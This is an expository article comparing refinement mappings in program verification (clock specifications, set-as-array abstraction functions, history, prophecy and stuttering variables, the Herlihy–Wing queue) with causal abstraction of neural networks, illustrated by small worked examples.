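# Refinement mappings in program verification and causal abstraction of neural networks

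## Specifications, implementations and networks as causal models

Refinement mappings and causal abstraction both relate a complicated system to a simpler description of it. Refinement mappings come from program verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers wanted. Causal abstraction comes from the study of cause and effect, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed a method based on it for analysing neural networks. Work in both fields centres on mapping the states of the complicated system to the states of the simple one, and on checking that the two systems continue to correspond under that map.

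A program verifier starts with a simple description, the requirement, and checks whether the program meets it. A researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has a finished network and no such description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, since they can inspect its weights and arithmetic. Those facts don't tell a human reader much, so the researcher proposes a simple description as a hypothesis about what the arithmetic amounts to.

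### Two clocks

Lamport (1998), in *Composition*, introduces the vocabulary of verification with a digital clock that displays only the hour. One variable, hr, is enough to describe it. A *state* is an assignment of values to variables, so [hr = 11] is a state of this clock. A *behaviour* is a sequence of states that the system passes through, such as 11, 12, 1, 2 and so on, and a *step* is a pair of neighbouring states in the sequence. Two formulas then settle which behaviours count as those of an hour clock. One gives the possible starting states: hr is any whole number from 1 to 12. The other relates the value before a step to the value after it, which carries a prime:

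hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1

Here "mod 12" means the remainder on division by 12, so 1 follows 12. A description like this, which gives the starting states and the permitted steps, is a *state machine*.

A *specification* describes all the behaviours a system may have. *Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) defines the central relation between specifications: S1 implements S2 when every behaviour that satisfies S1 also satisfies S2. People usually call the more detailed of the two the *implementation*. Lamport treats the two as differing only in detail, so the same description can implement a simpler one and be the specification for a more detailed one.

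Now add a minute display. The new clock has two variables, and its steps obey

min′ = (min + 1) mod 60

hr′ = (hr mod 12) + 1 if min = 59, and hr′ = hr otherwise

The map from this clock to the hour clock ignores the minutes, so 7:00, 7:20 and 7:59 all become 7. It sends 60 of the 720 states to each of the hour clock's 12.

Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, tells a story about a clock with tape over its minute display. A mathematician in hospital is given the clock, together with the hour-clock specification above. Later the doctor lets his friends take the tape off, and he objects. Removing the tape can't change what the hour display does, so its readings should still satisfy the specification, but they don't. The specification requires hr to change at every step, whereas the clock with minutes takes 59 steps in a row that leave hr unchanged. He is right, and the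 fault is in the specification, which should allow steps that leave hr unchanged, known as stuttering steps. With that change, the clock with minutes implements the hour clock. This also agrees with common sense, since someone who asks for a device that displays the hour has no complaint if it displays the minute too.

Stuttering steps matter beyond this pair of clocks because, in this style of specification, a state assigns values to all possible variables, including ones unrelated to the clock. In Lamport's example of a clock in a railway station, a signal may turn from red to green while the hour stays at 12, so a specification of the clock must allow steps that leave the hour unchanged. *Stuttering Steps* points out that a specification that required the minute display to change at every step would imply that the universe contains no clock that displays seconds.

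With this allowance, a clock that stops forever at 12 also satisfies the specification, so Lamport adds a separate condition, called fairness, to rule that out. Lamport and Merz keep such conditions apart from the rest of a specification because verifiers use different methods to prove that a system never takes a wrong step than to prove that it keeps going.

### A network small enough to work by hand

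A neural network is also a system of variables, usually a very large one. Its input numbers pass through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's *activation*. One common function is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

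Geiger and colleagues give a tiny example, which finds the larger of two positive numbers X1 and X2 with three neurons in the middle:

Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)

Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)

Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)

Z = ½ (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)

For the inputs 3 and 5, the middle neurons Y1, Y2 and Y3 take the values 0, 2 and 8, and the output Z is 5. The method works because Y1 + Y2 equals the difference between the two inputs, Y3 equals their sum, and the sum plus the difference is always twice the larger input.

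Those four equations and the two inputs form a causal model. A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a *mechanism*, a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. Y1 depends on X1 because changing X1 alone can change Y1. In a layered network, no layer feeds back into an earlier one, so each input determines exactly one value for every variable. A network with billions of neurons can be modeled the same way, with more equations.

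Neural networks are unusual among causal systems because someone who runs one can set any activation to a chosen value, hold everything upstream of it fixed and observe the effect. Each activation is a number in the computer's memory, so a program can copy or overwrite it. An economist can't do the same with the inflation rate. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies in this respect, and conclude that researchers can hold claims about a network's structure to the highest standard of experimental testing.

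An *intervention* uses that access to replace the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants, while the network computes the rest as usual. Suppose the input is again 3 and 5, and a researcher sets Y1 to 12 and Y2 to 0, the values these neurons take when the input is 13 and 1.

| Run | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary run on 3 and 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
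| Ordinary run on 13 and 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 14 | 13 |
| Run on 3 and 5, with Y1 set to 12 and Y2 set to 0 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Y3 stays at 8 because it doesn't depend on Y1 or Y2. The output, 10, is half the total of the old sum, 8, and the new difference, 12, and is not the larger of 3 and 5 or of 13 and 1. It therefore gives evidence about how the network gets its answers, which the first two rows alone do not. No pair of positive inputs would give the middle neurons these values, since two positive numbers with a sum of 8 can't differ by 12.

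### The square

Both fields test a map from a detailed system to a simple one by comparing two routes. One route runs the detailed system and then translates the result. The other translates the starting state and then runs the simple system. The two routes form a square when drawn as a diagram, and the square *commutes* if they always end at the same place.

If the detailed clock starts at 7:59, one step takes it to 8:00, which translates to 8. Translating 7:59 first gives 7, and one step of the hour clock then also gives 8. From 7:20, the detailed clock moves to 7:21, which translates to 7, and the hour clock matches this with a stuttering step, staying at 7.

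The forum post *Research agenda formalizing abstractions of computations* states the square for computation in general. A computation has a set of memory states and a function f that performs one step. An abstraction is a function A from memory states to simpler states, and some function f′ on the simpler states must satisfy A(f(m)) = f′(A(m)) for every memory state m. This version is stricter than the one the clocks satisfy. No function f′ can give the next hour from the current hour alone, because 7 stays 7 at most steps and becomes 8 at one step in sixty. The clocks satisfy the looser version because the hour-clock specification permits either. In the discussion under the post, the author suggests another remedy, letting the abstraction also pick out which moments count as steps of the simple system.

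In the causal version, the researcher also intervenes on the network, so the map must translate interventions as well as states. One simple description of the network above (not the one that Geiger and colleagues give) has two intermediate variables, a difference D and a sum S, and outputs half of D + S. The map takes D to be Y1 + Y2 and S to be Y3. Under the intervention in the last row of the table, which sets Y1 to 12 and Y2 to 0, the network outputs 10. The map translates this intervention into "set D to 12". With that change, the simple description run on 3 and 5 also outputs ½ (12 + 8) = 10.

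The two fields are formally related. Geiger and colleagues note that abstract interpretation, a long-standing way of analysing programs by running them on coarse descriptions of values instead of the values themselves, is a special case of their causal square. From the verification side, *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) shows how to shrink a network by merging neurons into groups. It proves that running the original network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the reduced network, provided that the input gives equal values to all neurons in the same group.

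A map that sends every state to the same abstract state makes the square commute but carries no information. Exact agreement may also be too much to expect. One reader of the forum post estimated a 20 percent chance that a safety result would be useful if it required the square to commute exactly. The post's author agreed that nearly every abstraction of a neural network will leak, meaning that the two routes around the square will sometimes disagree, but expected most of the exact theory to carry over to approximate abstractions.

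### Three questions for any guarantee

When someone claims that a simple description fits a detailed system, it is useful to ask which cases and variables the claim covers and what it assumes.

A proof that one clock implements another covers every behaviour of the detailed clock, but only the states that clock can reach. Lamport gives the example of two formulas for the next hour, "(hr mod 12) + 1" and "1 if hr is 12, otherwise hr + 1". They agree on every reading a clock can show, but at hr = 25 they give 2 and 26. This difference doesn't matter because a clock that starts between 1 and 12 never reaches 25, though the proof has to include that fact. An intervention, by contrast, pushes a network into states it would never enter on its own, so a causal claim has to come with a list of the interventions it covers.

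The network above shows how much can depend on that list. Geiger and colleagues reduce it to a model with one yes-or-no variable in the middle, for whether X1 is at least as large as X2, and an output that picks X1 if the answer is yes and X2 if it is no. The network and the model agree on every pair of positive numbers. Under the intervention from the table, the values 12 and 0 translate to "yes", so the model picks X1 and outputs 3, while the network outputs 10. Geiger and colleagues present this model as an exact abstraction of the network, but by this arithmetic, which is not in their paper, the match fails for that intervention.

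A specification of the variable hr constrains no other variable, just as the equation x + y = 1 doesn't constrain z. A clock whose minute display shows gibberish is still a correct hour clock. In causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues similarly let a map ignore any neurons that match nothing in the simple model, and a claim made under such a map doesn't cover those neurons.

The fields also treat the internal variables of a description differently. In Lamport's story, the hospital clock breaks, and its replacement changes its two displays one after the other, so that it goes from 7:59 to 7:00 to 8:00. To distinguish a real 7:00 from a passing one, the new specification needs an extra variable, chg, which is true while the hour is changing. This variable needn't correspond to anything on the clock, which only has to behave as if chg existed. An interpretability researcher needs more than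 this, because the explanation consists of the claim that something inside the network plays the part of D.

Lamport acknowledges that his clock models leave things out. A real display passes through a continuum of physical states between 12:49 and 12:50, but in the model it jumps from one to the other. The model also ignores that a clock is supposed to tell the time, so a clock that runs twice as fast as it should, or three hours behind, still satisfies the specification. A causal model of a network is closer to its object because its equations are the ones the computer evaluates, although the equations use real numbers and the computer rounds. Its assumptions more often concern the inputs. For example, the little network finds the larger of two numbers only if their sum is zero or more, because the ReLU in Y3 turns a negative sum into zero. Given −3 and −5, it outputs 1 instead of −3.

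## How a refinement mapping proves an implementation correct

It is easy to see that ignoring the minutes turns one clock into the other, but a program that stores its data in a less obvious form needs a proof. Hoare (1972) developed a method for such proofs in *Proof of correctness of data representations*, and verification researchers later extended it from data structures to whole systems. An array that stores a set illustrates the method.

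### A set stored as an array

Suppose a program needs a set of whole numbers and keeps it in an array, a row of numbered memory cells. Unlike a set, an array has an order and can hold the same number twice. People who use the set want to think only about its members, so the programmer has to make the array behave like a set.

The *abstraction function* maps each array to the set it represents, which here is the set of all numbers in the array. It maps both [3, 5] and [5, 3] to {3, 5}. Because several arrays can represent the same set, there is no function from sets to the arrays that represent them. For this reason, *Class Invariants* (2016) calls Hoare's term "representation function" a slip.

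The *representation invariant* states which arrays are well formed. For instance, the programmer might require that no number occur twice. Grossman (2014), in the lecture slides *Abstraction Functions*, defines the abstraction function only on objects that meet the invariant, so under the no-duplicates rule [3, 5, 3] doesn't stand for any set.

Each operation, such as adding a number, has an abstract description in terms of sets and a concrete one in terms of arrays. Each description consists of a precondition, which must be true when the operation starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025) restates what Hoare requires a prover to show for every operation:

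- The code meets its concrete description and leaves the array well formed.
- If the array is well formed and the abstract precondition is true of the set it stands for, then the concrete precondition is true of the array.
- If the concrete postcondition is true of the array, then the abstract postcondition is true of the set.

A University of Washington course exercise has code that adds a number n to a set stored as an array. If n is already in the array, the code changes nothing. Otherwise it makes an array one cell longer, with n at the front. Adding 7 to [3, 5] gives [7, 3, 5], which stands for {3, 5, 7}, the same set that results from adding 7 directly to {3, 5}. The new array has no duplicates because the code adds n only when n is absent.

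If the programmer instead requires the array to be sorted, the same code is wrong, according to the exercise's solution. The array [7, 3, 5] still represents the right set, but a later search can fail. Programmers usually keep an array sorted so they can use binary search, which checks the middle cell and discards the half that can't contain the number. A binary search for 7 in [7, 3, 5] checks 3, discards everything to its left, finds only 5 and reports that 7 is missing.

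Operations also rely on the invariant. For example, a removal operation that deletes only the first copy it finds would turn [3, 5, 3] into [5, 3], which still contains 3. The code is correct only because no operation leaves duplicates behind. An operation may break the invariant while running, as long as it restores the invariant before it ends.

The condition on preconditions catches a different kind of mistake. If the array has room for 100 numbers, the concrete operation can add a number only when a cell is free, but the abstract operation can always add one to its unlimited set. The proof therefore fails, and the programmer has to change the abstract description to a set of at most 100 members.

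### From operations to behaviours

Hoare's conditions suit an operation that starts, finishes and returns a result. But a server may run indefinitely while interacting with users, so its correctness depends on the whole sequence of states. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, credit Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport with generalising the abstraction function to concurrent systems, in which several things happen at once, and calling the result a refinement mapping.

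A refinement mapping proves that one description implements another, a relation also called *inclusion of behaviours*. The implementation may allow fewer behaviours than the specification. For example, a server that always answers the oldest request first implements a specification that lets the server answer waiting requests in any order.

The comparison covers only externally visible behaviour. *External variables* describe the actual state of the system, such as what a display shows. *Internal variables*, like chg in the clock with two displays, only help to describe how the external ones change. An external behaviour satisfies a specification if the internal variables can be given values in each state that make the specification's formulas true.

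Lamport and Merz call two behaviours stuttering-equivalent if they differ only in stuttering steps, which leave the state unchanged, and they write only specifications that accept both or neither. An implementation can therefore take ten small steps where the specification takes one. Under this convention, every behaviour is infinite, and a system that stops repeats its last state forever.

### The averaging example

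Lamport and Merz explain refinement mappings with a system that receives integers one at a time and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers so far. The external variable `in` holds the latest integer until the system has produced its output, then returns to a special value, `rdy` (for "ready"). The other external variable, `out`, holds the latest average.

Specification A has two internal variables: num, the number of outputs so far, and sum, the total of the integers that went into them. At the start, in = rdy and the other three variables are 0. A permits two kinds of step:

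- **Input:** in = rdy, in′ is any integer, and out, num and sum stay the same.
- **Output:** in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, sum′ = sum + in, num′ = num + 1, and out′ = sum′ / num′.

Specification B has one internal variable, seq, which holds the entire sequence of integers received. At the start, in = rdy, out = 0 and seq is the empty sequence ⟨ ⟩. Its steps are:

- **Input:** in = rdy, in′ is any integer, seq′ is seq with in′ added at the end, and out stays the same.
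- **Output:** in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, out′ = Sum(seq) / Len(seq), and seq stays the same.

Sum(seq) is the total of the sequence and Len(seq) is its length. To prove that B implements A, someone has to supply values of num and sum for every state in every behaviour of B. Those values could in principle depend on the whole behaviour, past and future. Lamport and Merz make them depend on the current state alone, so the refinement mapping consists of two expressions in B's variables, one for num and one for sum. The external variables in and out map to themselves. The mapping must meet two conditions:

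- **RM1:** if a state is a possible starting state of B, the mapped state is a possible starting state of A.
- **RM2:** if B permits a step, the mapped step is one that A permits or one that leaves all of A's variables unchanged.

An obvious first attempt sets num to Len(seq) and sum to Sum(seq). It fails as soon as the first integer arrives. B adds the integer to seq immediately, so num would go from 0 to 1, but A doesn't count an integer until it outputs the average. The mapping has to leave out the newest integer while the output is pending:

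num ← Len(seq) if in = rdy, and Len(Front(seq)) otherwise

sum ← Sum(seq) if in = rdy, and Sum(Front(seq)) otherwise

Here Front(seq) is seq without its last element, and Front(⟨ ⟩) is ⟨ ⟩. If the inputs are 3 and −2, B determines the values of in, out and seq, and the mapping computes the last two columns:

| Event | in | out | seq | num | sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | rdy | 0 | ⟨ ⟩ | 0 | 0 |
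| 3 arrives | 3 | 0 | ⟨3⟩ | 0 | 0 |
| Output | rdy | 3 | ⟨3⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| −2 arrives | −2 | 3 | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 1 | 3 |
| Output | rdy | ½ | ⟨3, −2⟩ | 2 | 1 |

Without the seq column, the rows of the table are a behaviour of A. At the last step, for example, A requires sum to become 3 + (−2) = 1, num to become 2 and out to become ½, and the table has these values.

A proof has to cover every sequence of integers. RM1 holds because an empty sequence has length 0 and total 0. Before an input step, in is rdy, so num is Len(seq). After the step, in is an integer, so num is the length of the new sequence without its last element, which is the same as before. The same argument applies to sum, so the mapped step is an input step of A.

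In an output step, num increases by 1, from Len(Front(seq)) to Len(seq), and sum increases by the last element of seq, from Sum(Front(seq)) to Sum(seq). A requires sum to increase by in. The step meets this requirement if seq is nonempty and its last element equals in.

### States the system never enters

RM2 doesn't guarantee that the last element of seq equals in. In a state with in = 5 and seq = ⟨3⟩, B permits an output step that sets out to 3. The mapping gives sum = 0 before the step and sum = 3 after it, but A requires the new sum to be 0 + 5 = 5. The mapped step isn't a stuttering step either, since in changes. RM2 is therefore false for this step, even though B implements A.

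(This counterexample is not the one in the paper. Lamport and Merz describe a case in which in′ = 42, but an output step always sets in′ to rdy, so their case can't be an output step.)

B can never get into the state with in = 5 and seq = ⟨3⟩, because the step that sets in to 5 also adds 5 to the end of seq. The proof therefore only needs RM2 for *reachable* states, those that occur in some behaviour of B. To use this fact, the prover has to write down a property that reachable states have and the troublesome ones lack. A statement that is true in every reachable state is an *invariant*, and Lamport and Merz use one with these parts:

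- in is an integer or rdy;
- out is an integer;
- seq is a finite sequence of integers;
- if in ≠ rdy, then seq is not empty and its last element equals in.

The part about `out` is wrong, since `out` is ½ in the last row of the table. The correct version is that `out` is a rational number. This change doesn't affect the rest of the proof, which uses the old value of `out` only to copy it.

A statement is an invariant if it is true in every starting state (I1) and every step from a state where it is true leads to another state where it is true (I2). The last part of the invariant only applies when in is not rdy, so it holds when B starts, with in = rdy, and after an output step, which sets in back to rdy. An input step adds the new value of in to the end of seq, which makes this part true.

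The invariant as printed, with "out is an integer", fails I2 at the last step of the table. The corrected invariant passes, and the prover may assume it both before and after the step when checking RM2. That assumption rules out in = 5 with seq = ⟨3⟩ and supplies the missing fact about output steps, so B implements A.

The array's representation invariant serves the same purpose by excluding arrays like [3, 5, 3], on which the operations would go wrong. Abadi and Lamport's original paper on refinement mappings excluded such states from the outset, so it didn't need to mention invariants separately.

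A statement can be true in every reachable state and still fail I2. One example is "hr is not 26" for the hour clock with the rule "1 if hr is 12, otherwise hr + 1". The unreachable reading 25 satisfies the statement, but the next step leads to 26. The prover has to strengthen the statement to "hr is a whole number from 1 to 12", which passes both checks and implies the original. In larger proofs, much of the work can be finding a strong enough statement.

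### Why single steps are enough

These checks apply to runs of any length. In any behaviour of B with states s1, s2, s3 and so on, the invariant is true in s1 by I1, and then in s2, s3 and every later state by I2. By RM1, the mapped version of s1 is a starting state of A, and by RM2, the mapped version of each step is a step of A or a stuttering step.

A behaviour satisfies a state machine if it starts in a permitted state and takes only permitted steps, so the whole mapped sequence satisfies A, even if it is infinite. The mapping doesn't change in or out, so an outside observer sees a sequence of inputs and averages that A allows. Stuttering steps of B need no separate check, because if in, out and seq don't change, neither do the values computed from them.

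This is ordinary mathematical induction, and it works because the mapping depends only on the current state. A also implements B, but because of this restriction, no mapping from A's variables can prove it. The values num = 2 and sum = 1 are consistent with both ⟨3, −2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩.

Software can check the argument. In their 2017 paper, Lamport and Merz use TLA+, a language for writing specifications, to describe a server that replies to each integer with Hi if it is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both, and None if it is neither. One version stores the set y of all integers received, and the other stores only the smallest, min, and the largest, max. The mapping from the first version to the second sets min to the smallest member of y and max to the largest, or to special infinite values when y is empty. Given 3 and then −2, both versions reply Both and then Lo.

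An engineer can write a proof that the mapping works and check it with a program called TLAPS. A quicker option is to limit the inputs to a finite set of integers and have a model checker, TLC, explore the possible states. With five possible integers, y can be only one of 32 sets, so TLC can cover runs of every length, but the result doesn't apply to inputs outside those five. Limiting the inputs wouldn't be enough for specification B of the averaging system, because seq grows with every input and B has infinitely many states even if every input is 3.

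### Systems that stop

RM1 and RM2 don't guarantee progress. A version of B that accepts the number 3 and then halts satisfies both, as does the hour clock that stops at 12. So does a clock whose minutes run from 59 back to 0 without ever changing the hour. This clock keeps taking steps, but under the mapping each one leaves the hour clock's state unchanged.

Verifiers distinguish *safety* properties from *liveness* properties. A safety property forbids something, such as outputting the wrong average, and any violation occurs at a definite point in a run. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as an output for every input. No finite part of a run can violate it, since the output might still come at the next step. Induction over steps works for RM1 and RM2 because they prove safety properties.

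Lamport and Merz therefore add a third condition, which applies when the specifications include liveness requirements:

- **RM3:** if a behaviour starts and proceeds as B permits and also meets B's liveness requirement, then the mapped behaviour meets A's liveness requirement.

RM3 concerns whole behaviours, so checking steps one at a time can't establish it. The hour clock's fairness condition, that the system never halts in a state where it could take a non-stuttering step, is too strong for the averaging system. An input is always possible when in = rdy, so the user would have to keep supplying numbers forever. A more sensible requirement for A is that every integer received is eventually followed by its output. If B has the same requirement, RM3 follows easily, since the mapping leaves the variable in unchanged and turns output steps of B into output steps of A. If B has no liveness requirement,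 the version that halts after receiving 3 is a legitimate behaviour of B, and RM3 fails.

### Proofs in layers

For a large program, a single mapping from the code to the specification may be too complicated to prove correct. Engineers can put intermediate descriptions between the two. If the code implements the first description, and the first implements the second, then the code also implements the second, because inclusion is transitive. The proofs of the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler both work in stages like this.

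AdaCore's *Multiple Levels of Models and Refinement* (2026) describes a recent industrial example. The engineer Claire Dross proved the correctness of a library of sets for SPARK, a programming language with tools for verification. The code is a more elaborate relative of the set stored as an array. It divides the elements into groups called buckets, using a function that computes an element's bucket from its value, so a search only has to look in one bucket. Dross's proof has four layers:

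| Layer | How it describes the set |
| --- | --- |
| Code | An array of elements linked into lists, and an array that gives the start of each list |
| Lower intermediate | A sequence of memory positions for each bucket, and a table of the element at each position |
| Upper intermediate | One sequence of positions for the whole set, and the same table |
| Top | A mathematical set, a sequence of elements in order, and a table for finding an element's place in that order |

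Each layer has Hoare-style preconditions and postconditions, and its proof may use only the published description of the layer below. Only the bottom layer deals with the linked lists, which need many inductive proofs and a lot of manual work. Dross proves that the set has no duplicates at the upper intermediate layer, where she can still use the buckets but no longer has to handle the links. This layer's invariant is the lower layer's invariant plus the no-duplicates rule.

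SPARK also distinguishes two kinds of invariant. Simple facts must always be true, for example that the number of elements is between zero and the capacity. AdaCore explains in an earlier post on the same library that the more complex condition, that the whole structure is valid, need only be true at the boundary of the package, so the code may break it temporarily while it updates the lists.

Once the intermediate layers were in place, Dross proved the top-level descriptions in a few days. The proofs needed almost no manual guidance apart from extra conditions linking those descriptions to the layer below. She had earlier used the same approach for an ordered set stored as a balanced tree, with successive layers for binary trees, ordered trees and balanced trees.

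SPARK's highest level of assurance, platinum, means full functional correctness. Dross points out that even the lower layers arguably reach it, since their descriptions are complete enough to prove everything above them. But a description in terms of buckets is much less useful to the library's users than one in terms of sets. The description that makes a library easiest to prove may not be the best one for proving programs that use it.

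## When a refinement mapping must exist

A refinement mapping is enough to prove that one system implements another, but a correct implementation doesn't always have one. For example, the averaging systems A and B implement each other, but a refinement mapping exists only from B to A.

*The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) describes three reasons a correct implementation may have no refinement mapping to its specification. The specification may keep information about the past that the implementation discards, make a choice before the implementation does, or take more steps than the implementation. In each case, the prover adds an *auxiliary variable* to the implementation, only for the proof, and then looks for a mapping from the enlarged implementation to the specification.

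The added variable must not change what the implementation does, and Lamport and Merz give two checks for this. First, deleting the variable from any behaviour of the enlarged system must leave a behaviour of the original. Second, every behaviour of the original must become a behaviour of the enlarged system once the prover fills in suitable values for the variable and, if necessary, adds stuttering steps.

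### Recording the past

A keeps only a count and a total of its past inputs, so no expression in its variables can supply seq, B's list of them. Lamport and Merz add a *history variable* h, which records the inputs:

- **Start:** as in A, and h = ⟨ ⟩.
- **Input:** as in A, and h′ is h with in′ added at the end.
- **Output:** as in A, and h′ = h.

The mapping is then seq ← h. Adding h is harmless because each rule only sets the next value of h and never prevents a step that A permits.

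The proof still needs an invariant, because the two systems calculate the average differently. A outputs (sum + in) / (num + 1), and B outputs Sum(seq) / Len(seq). These agree if num and sum are the length and total of h, excluding any input that has no output yet, and if that input is the last element of h. For example, if h = ⟨3, −2⟩ and −2 has no output yet, then num is 1, sum is 3 and in is −2, so both formulas give ½. The expressions that defined the mapping from B to A now serve as an invariant of the enlarged A.

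Abadi and Lamport give a more extreme case. A specification describes a clock that keeps an ever-growing internal count and displays some number of the count's final binary digits. A device that alternates between 0 and 1 forever implements this specification, although the device's state holds no count. Adding a history variable that counts the device's steps provides the count.

### Predicting the future

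Now hide the variable in, so that an outside observer of A sees only the averages in out. Lamport and Merz define a system C that works like A but has one more kind of step:

- **Undo:** in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, and out, num and sum stay the same.

An input that C receives and then undoes has no visible effect, so C and A produce the same visible behaviours. A refinement mapping that proves C implements A has to assign a value of A's variable `in` to each state of C.

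Suppose 3 has just arrived in C. If the mapping sets A's in to 3 and C then undoes the input, A has no matching step, because A can't discard an input. A history variable could keep the mapped value at 3 after the undo, but C might then receive 7 and output 7, while A could output only 3. If the mapping instead leaves A's in at rdy, it fails when C outputs 3, since A can't output anything without an input. The right value depends on what C does next, and C's past is the same in both cases.

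A *prophecy variable* p supplies the missing information. Its value is "do" if the next output or undo step will be an output, and "undo" if it will be an undo:

- **Start:** as in C, and p is either value.
- **Input:** as in C, and p stays the same.
- **Output:** as in C, but only if p = do. The new value of p is either one.
- **Undo:** as in C, but only if p = undo. The new value of p is either one.

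The mapping leaves out, num and sum alone and hides any input that C is going to undo:

in ← rdy if p = undo, and in otherwise

| Event in C | in | out | p | in under the mapping | Matching step of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | rdy | 0 | undo | rdy | |
| 3 arrives | 3 | 0 | undo | rdy | stuttering |
| Undo | rdy | 0 | do | rdy | stuttering |
| 7 arrives | 7 | 0 | do | 7 | input |
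| Output | rdy | 7 | undo | rdy | output |

The same idea works for a system with a queue of waiting inputs, where an undo step discards the input at the front. The prophecy variable is a list with one prediction for each waiting input. If the queue is ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and the predictions are do, undo, undo, do and undo, the mapping gives ⟨3, 4⟩.

### Why a wrong prediction does no harm

The enlarged system permits an undo step only when p = undo, so p never predicts an output just before C undoes the input. The system still has all of C's behaviours, because given any complete behaviour of C, the prover can look ahead to each output or undo and fill in p accordingly. If neither ever happens again, the value of p doesn't matter, as Merz (2017) points out in *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables*.

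Lamport and Merz also consider a prediction that can't come true. A counter x starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step, and they add a variable p whose value is "go" or "stop". The value "stop" predicts a step that no state permits, so once p = stop the counter never moves again. Adding p doesn't change the visible behaviours. Without a liveness requirement, the original counter may also halt at any time. If a liveness requirement makes the original keep counting, it applies to the enlarged counter too, and rules out every behaviour in which p becomes "stop".

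Lamport and Merz agree that a specification like this is weird. They think readers who find it hard to understand are treating a specification as instructions for producing a behaviour one step at a time, when it is a condition that a whole behaviour either meets or doesn't. Nobody has to build the enlarged system, since it appears only in the proof.

### Adding steps

An hour clock implements a clock with hours and minutes if the minutes are hidden. This reverses the earlier example, in which the more detailed clock implemented the simpler one, and here no refinement mapping exists. A mapping would have to assign a minute to each hour. The hour clock goes from 7 to 8 in one step, and the detailed clock can do that only by going from 7:59 to 8:00, so 8 has to map to 8:00. But the hour clock's next step, from 8 to 9, requires 8 to map to 8:59.

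The hour clock needs 59 more steps per hour, and a *stuttering variable* s adds them. Each change of the hour sets s to 59. Each extra step then lowers s by 1 and leaves hr unchanged, and the hour can change again only when s = 0. One mapping that works is

min ← 59 − s

When the hour changes to 8, s is 59 and the mapped time is 8:00. After 59 extra steps, s is 0 and the mapped time is 8:59, so the next step correctly gives 9:00.

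In their 1988 paper, Abadi and Lamport also used prophecy variables to add stuttering steps, but Lamport and Merz find a separate stuttering variable more convenient. A stuttering variable can even replace the prophecy variable for C. The prover adds one stuttering step just before each output and maps it to A's input step, so A receives a number only when C is about to output the average. Lamport and Merz warn that this works only because the example unrealistically hides the inputs and shows the outputs.

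In *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications*, Hesselink (2014) suggests that when an implementation takes fewer steps than its specification, the specification may not be abstract enough. He therefore develops two versions of his theory, one that forbids extra stuttering in the implementation and one that allows it.

### The Herlihy–Wing queue

Prophecy variables arose from a problem with real concurrent programs. Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing introduced *linearizability*, a correctness standard for data that several processes share. It requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. Their paper included a linearizable queue that has no refinement mapping to the usual specification of a queue, a sequence in which values join at the back and leave from the front.

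The blog post *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!* works through the problem for a queue stored in an unlimited array. To add a value, a process reserves the next free slot, then writes the value into it in a separate step. To remove a value, a process searches the slots from the beginning and takes the first value it finds.

Suppose process 1 has reserved the first slot for A but hasn't written A yet. Process 2 has reserved the second slot and written B. Process 3 wants to remove a value and is about to look in the first slot. The mapping has to say what the queue contains at this moment, and each of the three plausible answers fails in one possible future:

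| Mapped queue | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| ⟨B⟩ | Process 1 writes A and process 3 takes it, so A would have to join at the front |
| ⟨A, B⟩ | Process 3 finds the first slot empty and takes B, which is at the back |
| ⟨B, A⟩ | Process 1 writes A and process 3 takes it, although it is at the back |

Herlihy and Wing mapped each state to a set of possible queues instead of a single one. With a prophecy variable, the prover can keep a single queue by predicting the order in which values will leave. The enlarged system adds one prediction to a list each time a process starts adding a value, and a process can remove a value only if it matches the first prediction on the list. The predictions can be any values, so for every run of the real queue, some list has the order right. A wrong list only blocks removals, and if the system halts as a result, the real queue still permits the halted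 run.

Abadi and Lamport credit Herlihy and Wing with the first example they saw in which history variables weren't enough, and Jim Saxe with the suggestion behind prophecy variables. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that Saxe had found a simple example and invented a more complicated rule to handle it. Lamport realised that he could keep the ordinary rule by adding a variable that predicts the future, and then remembered Herlihy and Wing's queue example. He had a hunch that history and prophecy variables were all anyone would need, and asked Abadi to try to prove it. Abadi returned a few weeks later, he says, with results that required some conditions Lamport hadn't suspected.

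### The completeness theorem and its conditions

Suppose that S1 implements S2. Abadi and Lamport's *completeness theorem* guarantees that a prover can add a history variable and then a prophecy variable to S1 so that a refinement mapping to S2 exists, provided that:

- S1 is machine closed;
- S2 has finite invisible nondeterminism;
- S2 is internally continuous.

In the proof, the history variable stores the entire run of S1 so far. The prophecy variable stores a partial run of S2 that looks the same from outside, and the mapping returns the last state of that run. The three conditions ensure this construction is possible.

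A specification combines a state machine, which gives the starting states and permitted steps, with a liveness requirement. It is **machine closed** if every finite run that the state machine permits can continue into a complete behaviour that also meets the liveness requirement. Hesselink gives an example of a specification that is not machine closed. A variable k starts at 0. When k is 0, the next step sets it to any positive number; otherwise, the next step subtracts 2. The liveness requirement is that k returns to 0 infinitely often. The state machine lets k become 3, but k then goes to 1, −1, −3 and so on, and never returns to 0.

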